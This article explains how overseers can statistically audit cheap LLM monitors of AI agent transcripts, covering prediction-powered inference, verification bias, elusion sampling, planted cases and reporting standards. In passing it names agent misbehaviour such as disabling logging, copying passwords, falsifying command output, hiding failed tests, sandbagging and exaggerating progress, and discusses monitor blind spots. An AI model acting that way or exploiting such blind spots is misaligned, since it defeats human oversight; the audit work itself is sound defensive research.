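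In the safety data, using three judges and three prompts would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. With cheap models, that may be affordable. At Claude Haiku 5.5's price, reading a million transcripts nine times would cost about $2,250 if each were the length of a web page. A design costing 120 times as much as the original would cut the standard error by only another 5%.

If a judge is equally strict with two AI systems, part of that strictness cancels out when they are compared, so it matters less than Messing's largest figure suggests. Disagreements between judges about particular responses may still distort the comparison if one system produces more of those responses.

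### Correcting the rate with a few trusted labels

A small random sample with trusted labels can correct the rate even if nobody knows why the coder makes mistakes. One group of methods, called prediction-powered inference (PPI), starts with the rate in the trusted sample and adjusts it using the cheap labels:

estimated rate = trusted rate in the sample + weight × (flag rate in all transcripts − flag rate in the sample)

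Suppose the company draws 1,000 of the new agent's transcripts at random and trained coders find 26 true cases, or 2.6%. The true rate is 2%, so the sample happens to contain too many cases. The company doesn't know the true rate, but it can see that the cheap coder flags 5.1% of the sample and only 4.54% of all transcripts. Weighting that difference by 0.35 lowers the estimate to 2.6% + 0.35 × (4.54% − 5.1%) = 2.4%.

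Because the sample is random, the coder's flag rate in the sample is the same on average as in all transcripts, so the adjustment adds no bias, however bad the coder is. The weight affects only the precision. The original version of PPI uses a weight of 1, while the refined version, PPI++, chooses the weight that makes the estimate most precise. A weight of 0 would ignore the cheap coder. Fiedler shows that the Rogan–Gladen correction amounts to using a weight of 1/J.

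The choice of weight matters a lot in the two-agent example. The table covers the case where the cheap coder has labelled a million transcripts from each agent, and a random 1,000 from each agent also have trusted labels.

| Method | Average estimate of the gap | 95% margin |
|---|---:|---:|
| Raw flag rates | 2.0 points | ±0.05 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | 0 | ±1.7 |
| PPI with a weight of 1 | 0 | ±1.3 |
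| Trusted labels alone | 0 | ±1.2 |
| PPI++ | 0 | ±1.0 |

All the corrected methods are right on average, but two are less precise than an estimate that ignores the cheap coder. The coder mislabels 3.3% of the new agent's transcripts, while only 2% are true cases, so estimating how often it errs is harder than estimating the prevalence directly. PPI++ avoids this problem by giving the cheap labels less weight. Fiedler reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more efficient than Rogan–Gladen for yes/no labels.

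PPI++ was the best method in Fiedler's biology test too. It correctly put Gemma 3 ahead of Qwen, but it estimated the gap at about 14 points instead of 4.8, and most of its intervals missed the true value. The method's theoretical guarantee is for average accuracy over many samples, so an overseer with an unlucky sample can still get a wrong estimate.

### Correcting individual labels for use in a regression

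An overseer might want to do more than estimate one rate, for example to test whether misbehaviour becomes more common in longer tasks. For this, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced design-based supervised learning, which replaces each label with a corrected one before running the regression. Transcripts outside the trusted sample keep their cheap labels. In its simplest form, the correction for those in the sample is:

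corrected label = cheap label + (trusted label − cheap label) / probability of being sampled

Suppose each transcript has a 10% chance of entering the sample. A sampled transcript that is harmless but was flagged by the coder gets a corrected label of 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.1 = −9. For each of these, an average of nine similar transcripts outside the sample keep their false label of 1, so the ten labels add up to the correct total of 0. A sampled case that the coder missed gets a corrected label of 10, which accounts for that case and, on average, nine similar misses outside the sample.

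The method requires labels the overseer can trust for a sample of transcripts. The overseer must also know each transcript's probability of entering that sample, and that probability can't be zero or very close to it. The method works however large or differential the coder's errors are, but the corrected labels are useful only in totals and regressions, not for finding individual cases.

Ludwig and colleagues recommend a similar correction, but they first ask whether there is a way of coding the texts that the researcher would trust if money and time were unlimited. If so, the cheap model substitutes for that procedure, and a sample coded both ways shows how the two differ. The researcher runs one regression on the cheap model's labels and another on its errors in the sample, then subtracts the second result from the first.

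They tested this on descriptions of bills in the US Congress, which human annotators with months of training had already sorted by policy topic. In each of 1,000 simulations, they drew 5,000 bills and revealed the human labels for 250 of them. The uncorrected estimates were often badly biased, and their 95% intervals often missed the target. The corrected intervals contained the target about 95% of the time, whichever model and prompt were used. Results were similar with as few as 125 human labels.

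The corrected estimates were also more accurate on average than estimates from the 250 human labels alone, for every model, prompt, topic and explanatory variable they tried. Overseers shouldn't expect this everywhere, because Ludwig and colleagues' formula shows that the cheap labels help only when they are accurate enough, and the topic of a bill is probably easier to code than an agent's intentions.

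### How many trusted labels can a cheap coder save?

When PPI++ estimates a single rate from a random sample, the maximum gain in precision depends on the correlation, r, between the cheap and trusted labels. With unlimited cheap labels, the estimate can be as precise as one based on 1 / (1 − r²) times as many trusted labels alone. The table applies this formula to the filter in the running example, which has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

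| Prevalence | What 1,000 trusted labels are worth with the filter's help |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 3,630 |
| 10% | 2,260 |
| 1% | 1,150 |
| 0.1% | 1,015 |

The filter saves nearly three quarters of the trusted labels at a prevalence of 50%, but only about 15 in every 1,000 at a prevalence of 0.1%. It can therefore be valuable for measuring how often users ask for medical advice but almost useless for measuring something as rare as agents disabling their logging.

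The formula implies that when true cases are the minority, a coder must make fewer errors than there are true cases to double the value of a random trusted sample. For example, a coder that catches all 1,000 true cases in the million transcripts but also raises 1,000 false alarms has an r² just under 0.5, which gives a gain of just under twofold. The filter makes 50,050 errors, so it falls far short of doubling the sample's value. Choosing the trusted sample at random is inefficient here, and an overseer can use the filter's flags to help choose a better one.

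Baumann and colleagues report less encouraging results on corrections than Ludwig and colleagues do. Adding human labels to uncorrected model labels left the rate of false differences at 30–38%. Design-based supervised learning lowered it substantially, and a related method, confidence-driven inference, lowered it to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But the corrections also raised the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels gave the lowest overall risk, about 20%.

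Part of this loss of statistical power is unavoidable. An uncorrected analysis of 10,000 labels treats every label as correct, so it finds many real differences but also many false ones. A corrected analysis gets most of its reliable information from the 100 trusted labels, so small differences no longer look significant.

That doesn't explain why the corrections sometimes did worse than the human labels alone. Poor cheap labels can add more noise than information, as the PPI example shows. Baumann and colleagues also used a much wider range of tasks than Ludwig and colleagues did. They measured success by whether the estimates fell on the right side of a significance cut-off, while Ludwig and colleagues looked at how far the estimates were from the target. An overseer can compute the margin of error with and without the cheap labels, and should drop the labels if they don't reduce it.

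### Errors that trusted labels share

All these methods correct the cheap model's labels towards the trusted coders' labels, so they can't fix a bad codebook. If the codebook defines deception as making a false statement, it will leave out agents that mislead users by omitting facts. The trusted coders and the cheap model will both follow that definition, so the corrected rate will still exclude those agents, however precise it is. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) found in simulations that neither a more accurate model nor a later statistical correction was enough to remove this kind of bias.

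Mistakes by the trusted coders also carry over into the corrected rate, and when the behaviour is rare, even a few can make that rate badly wrong. Suppose trained coders in the running example catch 90% of true cases and wrongly mark 1% of harmless transcripts. They would report a prevalence of 1.1%, eleven times the true figure, and a correction based on their labels would move the estimate toward 1.1% too. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* proposes treating both the human and the model labels as noisy and using a second, independent human coder to estimate the real relationship. This requires assumptions about how the coders' errors are related, and the number of labels needed depends on how reliable the human coders are. A first step that takes less work is to have someone recheck every transcript the trusted coders marked as a true case, since at this prevalence most of those marks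 would be wrong.

The trusted sample also has to come from the material the overseer wants to measure. A 2026 lecture for the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) discusses the case where researchers have trusted measurements only from another region or period, and so need an assumption about how the errors carry over. An overseer who reuses last year's trusted labels for this year's agent assumes that the coder makes the same mistakes on both. A few hundred trusted labels from the new agent would reveal a large change in the error rates, but they could easily miss a smaller change that would still distort the estimate of a rare behaviour.

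## How can an audit find what the filter missed?

An audit can find what the filter missed only if it includes trusted labels for some of the transcripts the filter discarded. In the running example, reviewers who carefully read all 50,850 flagged transcripts would find 900 true cases. They could report the filter's precision, 1.8%, but not its sensitivity, because they would know only about the true cases it caught. The filter would seem to catch 100% of true cases whether it had missed 100 or 10,000.

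Medical researchers call this verification bias. Patients who screen negative rarely get the definitive test, such as a biopsy, so nobody learns how many of them are ill. Researchers often overlook this bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found it in 54% of them.

Lawyers have the same problem when they search a company's files for documents relevant to a lawsuit. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 study in which lawyers and paralegals searched for documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average they had found 20%. About 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, and Grossman and Cormack think people often mistake such high precision for a sign that little is missing.

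### The Begg–Greenes correction

If somebody has checked at least some of the discarded items, a method by Begg and Greenes can correct the bias:

1. Take the share of true cases among the flagged items that people checked, and multiply it by the number of all flagged items.
2. Do the same for the discarded items.
3. Divide the first result by the sum of the two. This is the corrected sensitivity.

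*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives the example of 500 patients scanned for cancer. The scan is abnormal for 100 patients, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 have cancer. Of the 400 patients with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those 40 have cancer. The scan found 50 of the 55 known cancers, an apparent sensitivity of 91%. But the cancer rate among biopsied patients was two thirds for abnormal scans and one eighth for normal scans. Applied to all 500 patients, those rates give about 67 and 50 cancers, so the scan probably found only 67 of 117, or 57%.

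In the running example, suppose reviewers also read a random 5% of the discarded transcripts and find five true cases. Each of the five stands for 20, so the corrected sensitivity is 900/(900 + 100), or 90%. Pooling everything they read without this weighting would give 900/905, or 99.4%.

The correction assumes that whether somebody checked an item depended only on recorded information, such as the filter's label, and not on whether the item was a true case. Overseers can easily break this assumption. Suppose the filter missed 100 true cases, and overseers find 20 of them by checking 1,000 discarded transcripts because users complained about them. Applying that 2% rate to all the discarded transcripts would give an estimate of about 19,000 missed cases.

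The correction sometimes relies on very little data, as a prostate cancer study shows. In *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) analysed 403 men who each had three screening tests, with a biopsy for those who tested positive on any of them. Of the men with three negative results, 220 had no biopsy and one did, because a computer system had flagged his scan. The Begg–Greenes formula applies that man's result to the 220 others, so it counts either all of them as having cancer or none. Day and colleagues cite advice to give the definitive test to a random sample of people who test negative.

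Even a random share gives a fragile result if it contains few missed cases. In the cancer scan example, finding one missed cancer instead of two would raise the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. Cronin and Vickers also discuss a real study of a cervical cancer test, which reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it found no missed cases. Finding one would have lowered that to 70%. By contrast, a large heart disease study found 32 missed cases, and finding 25 or 40 instead would have changed its estimate of 65% by only about three points. The precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many missed cases the checkers find, so an overseer needs a sample of discarded material large enough to contain several.

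### Sampling the discarded material

Lawyers call this kind of check an elusion test. They read a random sample of the documents their software excluded and count the relevant ones. The share of the sample that is relevant is the elusion rate. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, describes the test as joining or even replacing older validation methods, partly because it is easy to understand.

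A filter can have a low elusion rate and still miss most of the true cases. The filter in the running example has an elusion rate of about 0.01%, since it missed 100 cases among 949,150 discarded transcripts. A filter that never flagged anything would have a rate of only 0.1%, even though it would miss every true case. Grossman and Cormack write that elusion on its own "conveys no useful information". To make it useful, an overseer has to multiply it by the number of discarded transcripts, which gives the number of missed cases, and compare that with the number of true cases the filter caught.

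A sample that contains no misses at all is the easiest to overinterpret. The true elusion rate could still be as high as about 3/n, by the same rule that applied earlier to false alarms. Statisticians call it the rule of three. It comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of finding nothing in n random transcripts when the true rate is p, to 5% and solving for p. (Grossman and Cormack use a stricter limit, which works out at about 3.7/n, so 1,600 documents without a miss still allow a rate of 0.23%.)

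The table applies the rule of three to the running example. The last column gives the chance that a sample contains none of the 100 cases the filter missed.

| Discarded transcripts read, with no misses found | Missed cases still possible | Lowest plausible sensitivity | Chance of finding none of the 100 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 2,850 | 24% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 285 | 76% | 35% |
| 30,000 | 95 | 90% | 4% |

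Reading 1,000 discarded transcripts is therefore nearly useless here. The sample will most likely contain no misses, and the overseer still won't know whether the filter catches nearly everything it should or only a quarter of it. Even if the filter never flagged anything, a sample of this size would contain no misses 37% of the time.

A random 5% sample of the discarded transcripts, the share that OpenAI sends for closer review, would have about 47,500 transcripts and include about five missed cases. If reviewers found exactly five, the 95% interval for the total number missed would run from about 32 to 233, which puts the filter's sensitivity between 79% and 97%. That result would rule out a very poor filter, but the range is too wide to distinguish a good filter from a mediocre one.

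### Passing or failing a filter

An overseer may only want to know whether the filter meets a minimum standard. The simplest test is to read a sample of discarded material and accept the filter if it contains no misses. Dimm, in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, calculates the sample this needs as:

sample size ≈ 3.7 / (prevalence × (1 − minimum sensitivity))

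With a prevalence of 0.1% and a minimum sensitivity of 70%, the sample would be about 12,300 transcripts. A filter with a sensitivity below 70% would rarely pass, but most good filters would fail too. The running example's filter, with a sensitivity of 90%, would pass less than 30% of the time, and a filter needs a sensitivity of about 94% to have an even chance. The overseer can't just keep drawing new samples until the filter passes, because a bad filter would also pass eventually.

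Dimm proposes testing in stages. For a standard of 75% sensitivity, reviewers read randomly chosen items from the whole collection until they have found 25 true cases. The filter passes if it caught at least 24 of them and fails if it caught 14 or fewer. Otherwise, the reviewers continue until they have found 50 true cases, then 100, 200 and 400 if necessary, with limits chosen to keep the total risk of a wrong verdict low. Testing a filter with 90% sensitivity would take about 50 true cases on average. Finding that many means reading about 500 items at a prevalence of 10%, which a law firm can easily do, but about 50,000 at a prevalence of 0.1%.

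Sampling from the whole collection also avoids a bias in how people judge the items. People who know that nearly everything they are reading is harmless may start to judge borderline items more leniently. Dimm points out that one lenient judgement can turn a fail into a pass when the sample comes only from discarded material and a single miss means failure.

Grossman and Cormack deal with this bias by mixing samples from three groups. Their protocol, which they adapted from a court order in an antitrust case about broiler chickens, takes 400 documents identified as relevant, 400 that human reviewers rejected and 1,600 that the software excluded. An expert labels all 2,400 in random order without knowing which group each came from. Multiplying the share of relevant documents in each sample by the size of its group gives an estimate of how many relevant documents the group contains. Together,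 these estimates give the sensitivity of the whole process, including the reviewers' mistakes. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* likewise recommends sampling reviewed documents as well as discarded ones, because sampling only the discarded ones can make sensitivity look too high.

The design is good, but its samples are too small for rare behaviour. The reviewer in the running example confirms 1,310 transcripts and rejects 49,540, and the process actually catches 81% of true cases. The samples of rejected and discarded transcripts would together contain fewer than one missed case on average. There is a 41% chance that they would contain none, which would make the estimate 100%. If they contained one, from the discarded transcripts, it would represent 593 cases and the estimate would fall to about 58%. Grossman and Cormack themselves warn that sampling can't give a reasonable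 estimate of a very small percentage.

### Reading more where misses are likely

Most transcripts in a simple random sample will be ones that the filter rated as clearly harmless. If the filter gives scores, an overseer can instead sample more heavily just below the threshold, where most misses should be, and less heavily further down.

The table shows one such design, based on the same two bell curves of scores as the earlier comparison of thresholds.

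| Filter's score | Discarded transcripts | Missed cases | Share read | Transcripts read | Each case found counts as |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Just below the threshold | 50,000 | 50 | 10% | 5,000 | 10 |
| Lower | 99,900 | 31 | 5% | 5,000 | 20 |
| Much lower | 299,700 | 17 | 2.5% | 7,500 | 40 |
| Lowest | 499,500 | 2 | 1% | 5,000 | 100 |

The last column is the inverse of the sampling chance, the same weight that design-based supervised learning uses. On average the weighted total is 5 × 10 + 1.55 × 20 + 0.425 × 40 + 0.02 × 100 = 100, the true number of misses. The design matches the precision of the 5% sample with about 22,500 readings instead of 47,500.

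The lowest group is worth sampling, even though it takes 5,000 readings and will probably yield nothing. That expectation assumes the scores follow the two bell curves, and they won't if the filter has a blind spot. Suppose the filter can't detect transcripts in which an agent falsified the output of its commands, and gives 200 of them scores near zero. Reading a random 1% of the lowest group would turn up about two, and weighting each by 100 would give an estimate of about 200. If the overseer read none of that group, no weighting could account for those cases, because they had no chance of entering the sample.

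A small sample of the lowest group gives only weak protection against missed cases, though. If 5,000 readings from that group turn up no misses, the rule of three still allows for up to about 300 in the group as a whole. A plain 5% sample would include nearly 25,000 readings from the same group, and finding no misses in those would lower the limit to 60. The weighted design needs far fewer readings because it relies on the filter's own scores to predict where the misses are. An overseer who has little reason to trust those scores should spread the sample more evenly across the groups.

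Scores may also be too crude for this. METR's monitors mostly gave scores close to 0 or 10, so there might be hardly any transcripts just below the threshold. A second cheap model from another company can help choose the sample. A model priced like Claude Haiku 5.5 could read all the discarded transcripts for less than $250 if each were the length of a web page. The overseer would sample heavily from the transcripts the second model flags and lightly from the rest.

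Grossman and Cormack also recommend targeted searches of the discarded material, which they compare to accountants looking for errors where they expect them. An overseer might search for commands that switch off logging, or for passwords the agent had no reason to use. Such a search can find a type of case that a random sample would almost certainly miss. Cases found this way can't be included in the estimate of sensitivity as if they came from a random sample, but even one may show a gap in the codebook or the prompt.

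The overseer should read every missed case closely, however it was found. According to Grossman and Cormack, perhaps 70% or more of the relevant documents in a typical legal search resemble each other and may be only marginally important, while some of the most important ones look quite different. A search that misses all the unusual ones is poor even if its sensitivity is high. For example, few overseers would be satisfied with a filter that catches 900 agents exaggerating their progress but misses 100 that copied passwords, although its sensitivity is 90%.

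### Planted and recorded cases

This takes so much reading because true cases are rare. An overseer can instead supply cases by writing transcripts of misbehaviour, instructing a model to misbehave, or collecting recordings of real incidents. The overseer then runs them through the pipeline and counts how many it catches. If the filter catches 180 of 200 planted cases, its sensitivity on such cases is between about 85% and 94%. This range is narrower than the one from the 5% sample, and it takes 200 transcripts instead of 47,500.

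The result applies only to cases like the planted ones. Suppose there are 1,000 real cases, half of them of a kind that nobody thought to plant, and the filter catches only 20% of that half. Its real sensitivity is then 55%, while the estimate from the planted cases is 90%. A random 5% of the discarded transcripts would contain about 22 of the 450 missed cases, which would make the problem hard to overlook.

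Planted cases can also be too easy. Someone who invents a deception usually makes it clearly deceptive, and METR's prompted examples of sandbagging often stated the intention outright. Recorded incidents are more realistic, but they come from the small share of misbehaviour that somebody noticed. Testing the filter on incidents that it found itself proves very little. Incidents that employees noticed on their own make a better test, but they are probably mostly blatant cases, which a filter is also likely to catch.

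OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) similarly divides the evaluation of the company's models between fixed tests for known risks and a combination of monitoring and adversarial auditing, in which people or models search for problems.

Later stages of the pipeline lose some of the cases that the filter flags, so the share of planted cases caught depends on the stage at which the overseer counts them. The overseer should put unmarked planted cases in at the start and count how many are left after each stage. The same test also measures how long detection takes, which matters a lot if the agent is still running.

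Random samples and planted cases work well together if the overseer adds new types of miss from the samples to the planted set. For example, if a random sample turns up an agent hiding a failed test, the overseer can plant 20 similar cases to check whether a new prompt catches them.

### Who labels the audit sample?

People would need almost 4,000 hours to read the 5% sample at five minutes per transcript. Claude Fable 5.2 could read it for about $950 if the transcripts were short, but the audit would then include the model's mistakes.

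Suppose the model has the 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity assumed earlier for the reviewer. Among about 47,500 transcripts, it would flag four or five of the five missed cases and about 475 harmless transcripts. An overseer who accepted these labels would conclude that the filter had missed around 9,600 cases and had a sensitivity below 9%.

People therefore need to check everything the strong model flags, which would take about 40 hours. This check removes the false alarms but doesn't find what the strong model missed. The strong model will miss more than usual if it tends to overlook the same kinds of material as the filter.

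Measuring those misses by checking transcripts that the strong model cleared would take too much reading. By the rule of three, even if people read 1,000 of them and found no misses, up to about 0.3% of the cleared transcripts could still be misses. It is more practical to mix planted cases into the audit sample before the strong model reads it. If the strong model finds 80 of 100, the overseer knows that it misses some cases and can treat the number of filter misses it finds as a minimum. Having a second strong model from another company read the same sample, and sending people whatever either model flags, would catch some of the remaining ones. If each model raised 475 false alarms, with no overlap, people would need about 80 hours to check them.

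Fang and colleagues suggest a similar way to produce trusted labels in general, in which a strong and ideally different model labels the material first and people check its labels. People should label at least part of the sample before they see the model's answers, for the reasons given earlier for blind coding.

Human labels are fallible too. Grossman and Cormack estimate that two equally qualified reviewers label the same documents differently about 30% of the time, so they treat a measured sensitivity of 70–80% as consistent with good work. They also describe a fairer comparison that, as of 2020, nobody had used. Two teams independently label the same sample, and one team's labels serve as the standard while the other's serve as a control. If the pipeline agrees with the standard at least as well as the control team does, it is doing about as well as people would. An overseer looking for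 dangerous behaviour may want better accuracy than that, but the control would still show how much of the disagreement comes from the task rather than the pipeline.

Labellers should apply the same standard to flagged and discarded transcripts. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls it differential verification when some patients get a different reference test from the rest, and warns that using the better test only for positive results makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. In one study of scans for blood clots in the lung, 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the standard X-ray test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of later evidence of a clot. The same problem arises in oversight when reviewers study each flagged transcript for ten minutes but presume that a discarded one is harmless unless something goes wrong later.

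### Checking for drift

An audit measures one filter on one body of text, and both can change. Fang and colleagues warn that companies may alter a hosted model without telling its users, and that even a different computing environment can change the labels. The text also changes as users find new uses for an agent and as new agents misbehave in new ways.

Two inexpensive checks can help distinguish a change in the filter from a change in the traffic. The first is to have the filter recode a fixed set of several hundred transcripts every week. If more labels change than in ordinary repeat runs, something about the filter has changed. The second is to watch the flag rate on live traffic. If that rate changes while the labels on the fixed set stay the same, the traffic has probably changed.

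Neither check is sensitive to new misses of rare behaviour. If the running example's filter went from catching 90% of true cases to catching 45%, its flag rate would fall only from 5.09% to 5.04%, a change hard to tell from chance. Among 200 planted cases, the number caught would drop from about 180 to about 90. A fresh set of planted cases is therefore better for detecting that a coder has got worse at recognising known misbehaviour, but only a new sample of discarded material can reveal new kinds of misbehaviour.

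### An audit step by step

The order of the steps matters, because each relies on the results of the earlier ones.

1. Write the codebook. Define the unit and the category, with examples of borderline cases. Decide now what sensitivity the pipeline needs, before anyone has a result to defend.
2. Have at least two people code a pilot sample blind. Where they disagree, revise the codebook, then test it on new texts. If they still can't agree, the category needs to change before any model codes it.
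3. Build the trusted sample from current traffic, including transcripts the filter flagged and ones it didn't. Record each transcript's chance of selection, and keep the whole sample out of the prompt. Add planted cases if true cases are too rare, but report their results separately.
4. Calculate sensitivity and specificity for each subgroup, such as each agent, language, type of task and length of transcript. Fang and colleagues advise planning the trusted sample around these groups. With 100 harmless transcripts per group and no false alarms, the false-alarm rate could still be 3%, so small groups will reveal only large differences.
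5. Set the thresholds, using the measured error rates, the cost of a miss and the number of transcripts reviewers can read. Choose them on one part of the trusted sample and measure the result on another, since a threshold will usually look best on the data used to choose it.
6. Sample the discarded material. Read more near the threshold and some at every score, shuffle in flagged transcripts, and hide the filter's labels from the people reading. Weight each miss by the inverse of its sampling chance. Run targeted searches as well, and look for anything the missed cases have in common.
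7. Repeat the relevant steps after every change of model, prompt or traffic. A new prompt requires new error rates and a new sample of discarded material, and a new type of agent may require a new codebook. If the audit led to a fix, test the fix on a fresh sample, because the old one contains the cases that inspired it.

An overseer with a small budget can shorten steps 3 and 4 if the filter is used only to choose what to read first. Step 6 is the one to keep in full if finding no flags will count as evidence that nothing happened.

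### What a pipeline should report

Readers outside a company can't repeat its audit, so they depend on what it publishes. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims about monitoring. These include whether monitors cover all internal uses of a model, whether they would detect a rogue deployment, and whether the monitors themselves are trusted. A report that allowed readers to judge such claims would contain at least:

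- the share of all activity that the pipeline read, for each type of use, and what happened to transcripts the coder refused or failed to label
- the codebook, the prompt, the exact model version, the settings and the thresholds, with the dates on which any of them changed
- how well people agreed when they applied the codebook independently
- the number of transcripts flagged, confirmed and discarded
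- how many discarded transcripts somebody read, how they were chosen, and how many misses turned up, even if there were none
- the estimated sensitivity of the whole pipeline, with its interval, and separate error rates for each important subgroup
- the number and types of planted cases, how many reached a person, how many that person acted on, and how long it took
- who produced the trusted labels, and how many of a model's labels people checked
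- every audit the pipeline failed, along with what the company changed afterwards

An audit's raw counts matter more than any summary. "No misses found in our audit" could describe a check of 1,000 transcripts or 30,000, and in the running example, finding no misses in 1,000 would be compatible with a filter that misses three quarters of the cases.
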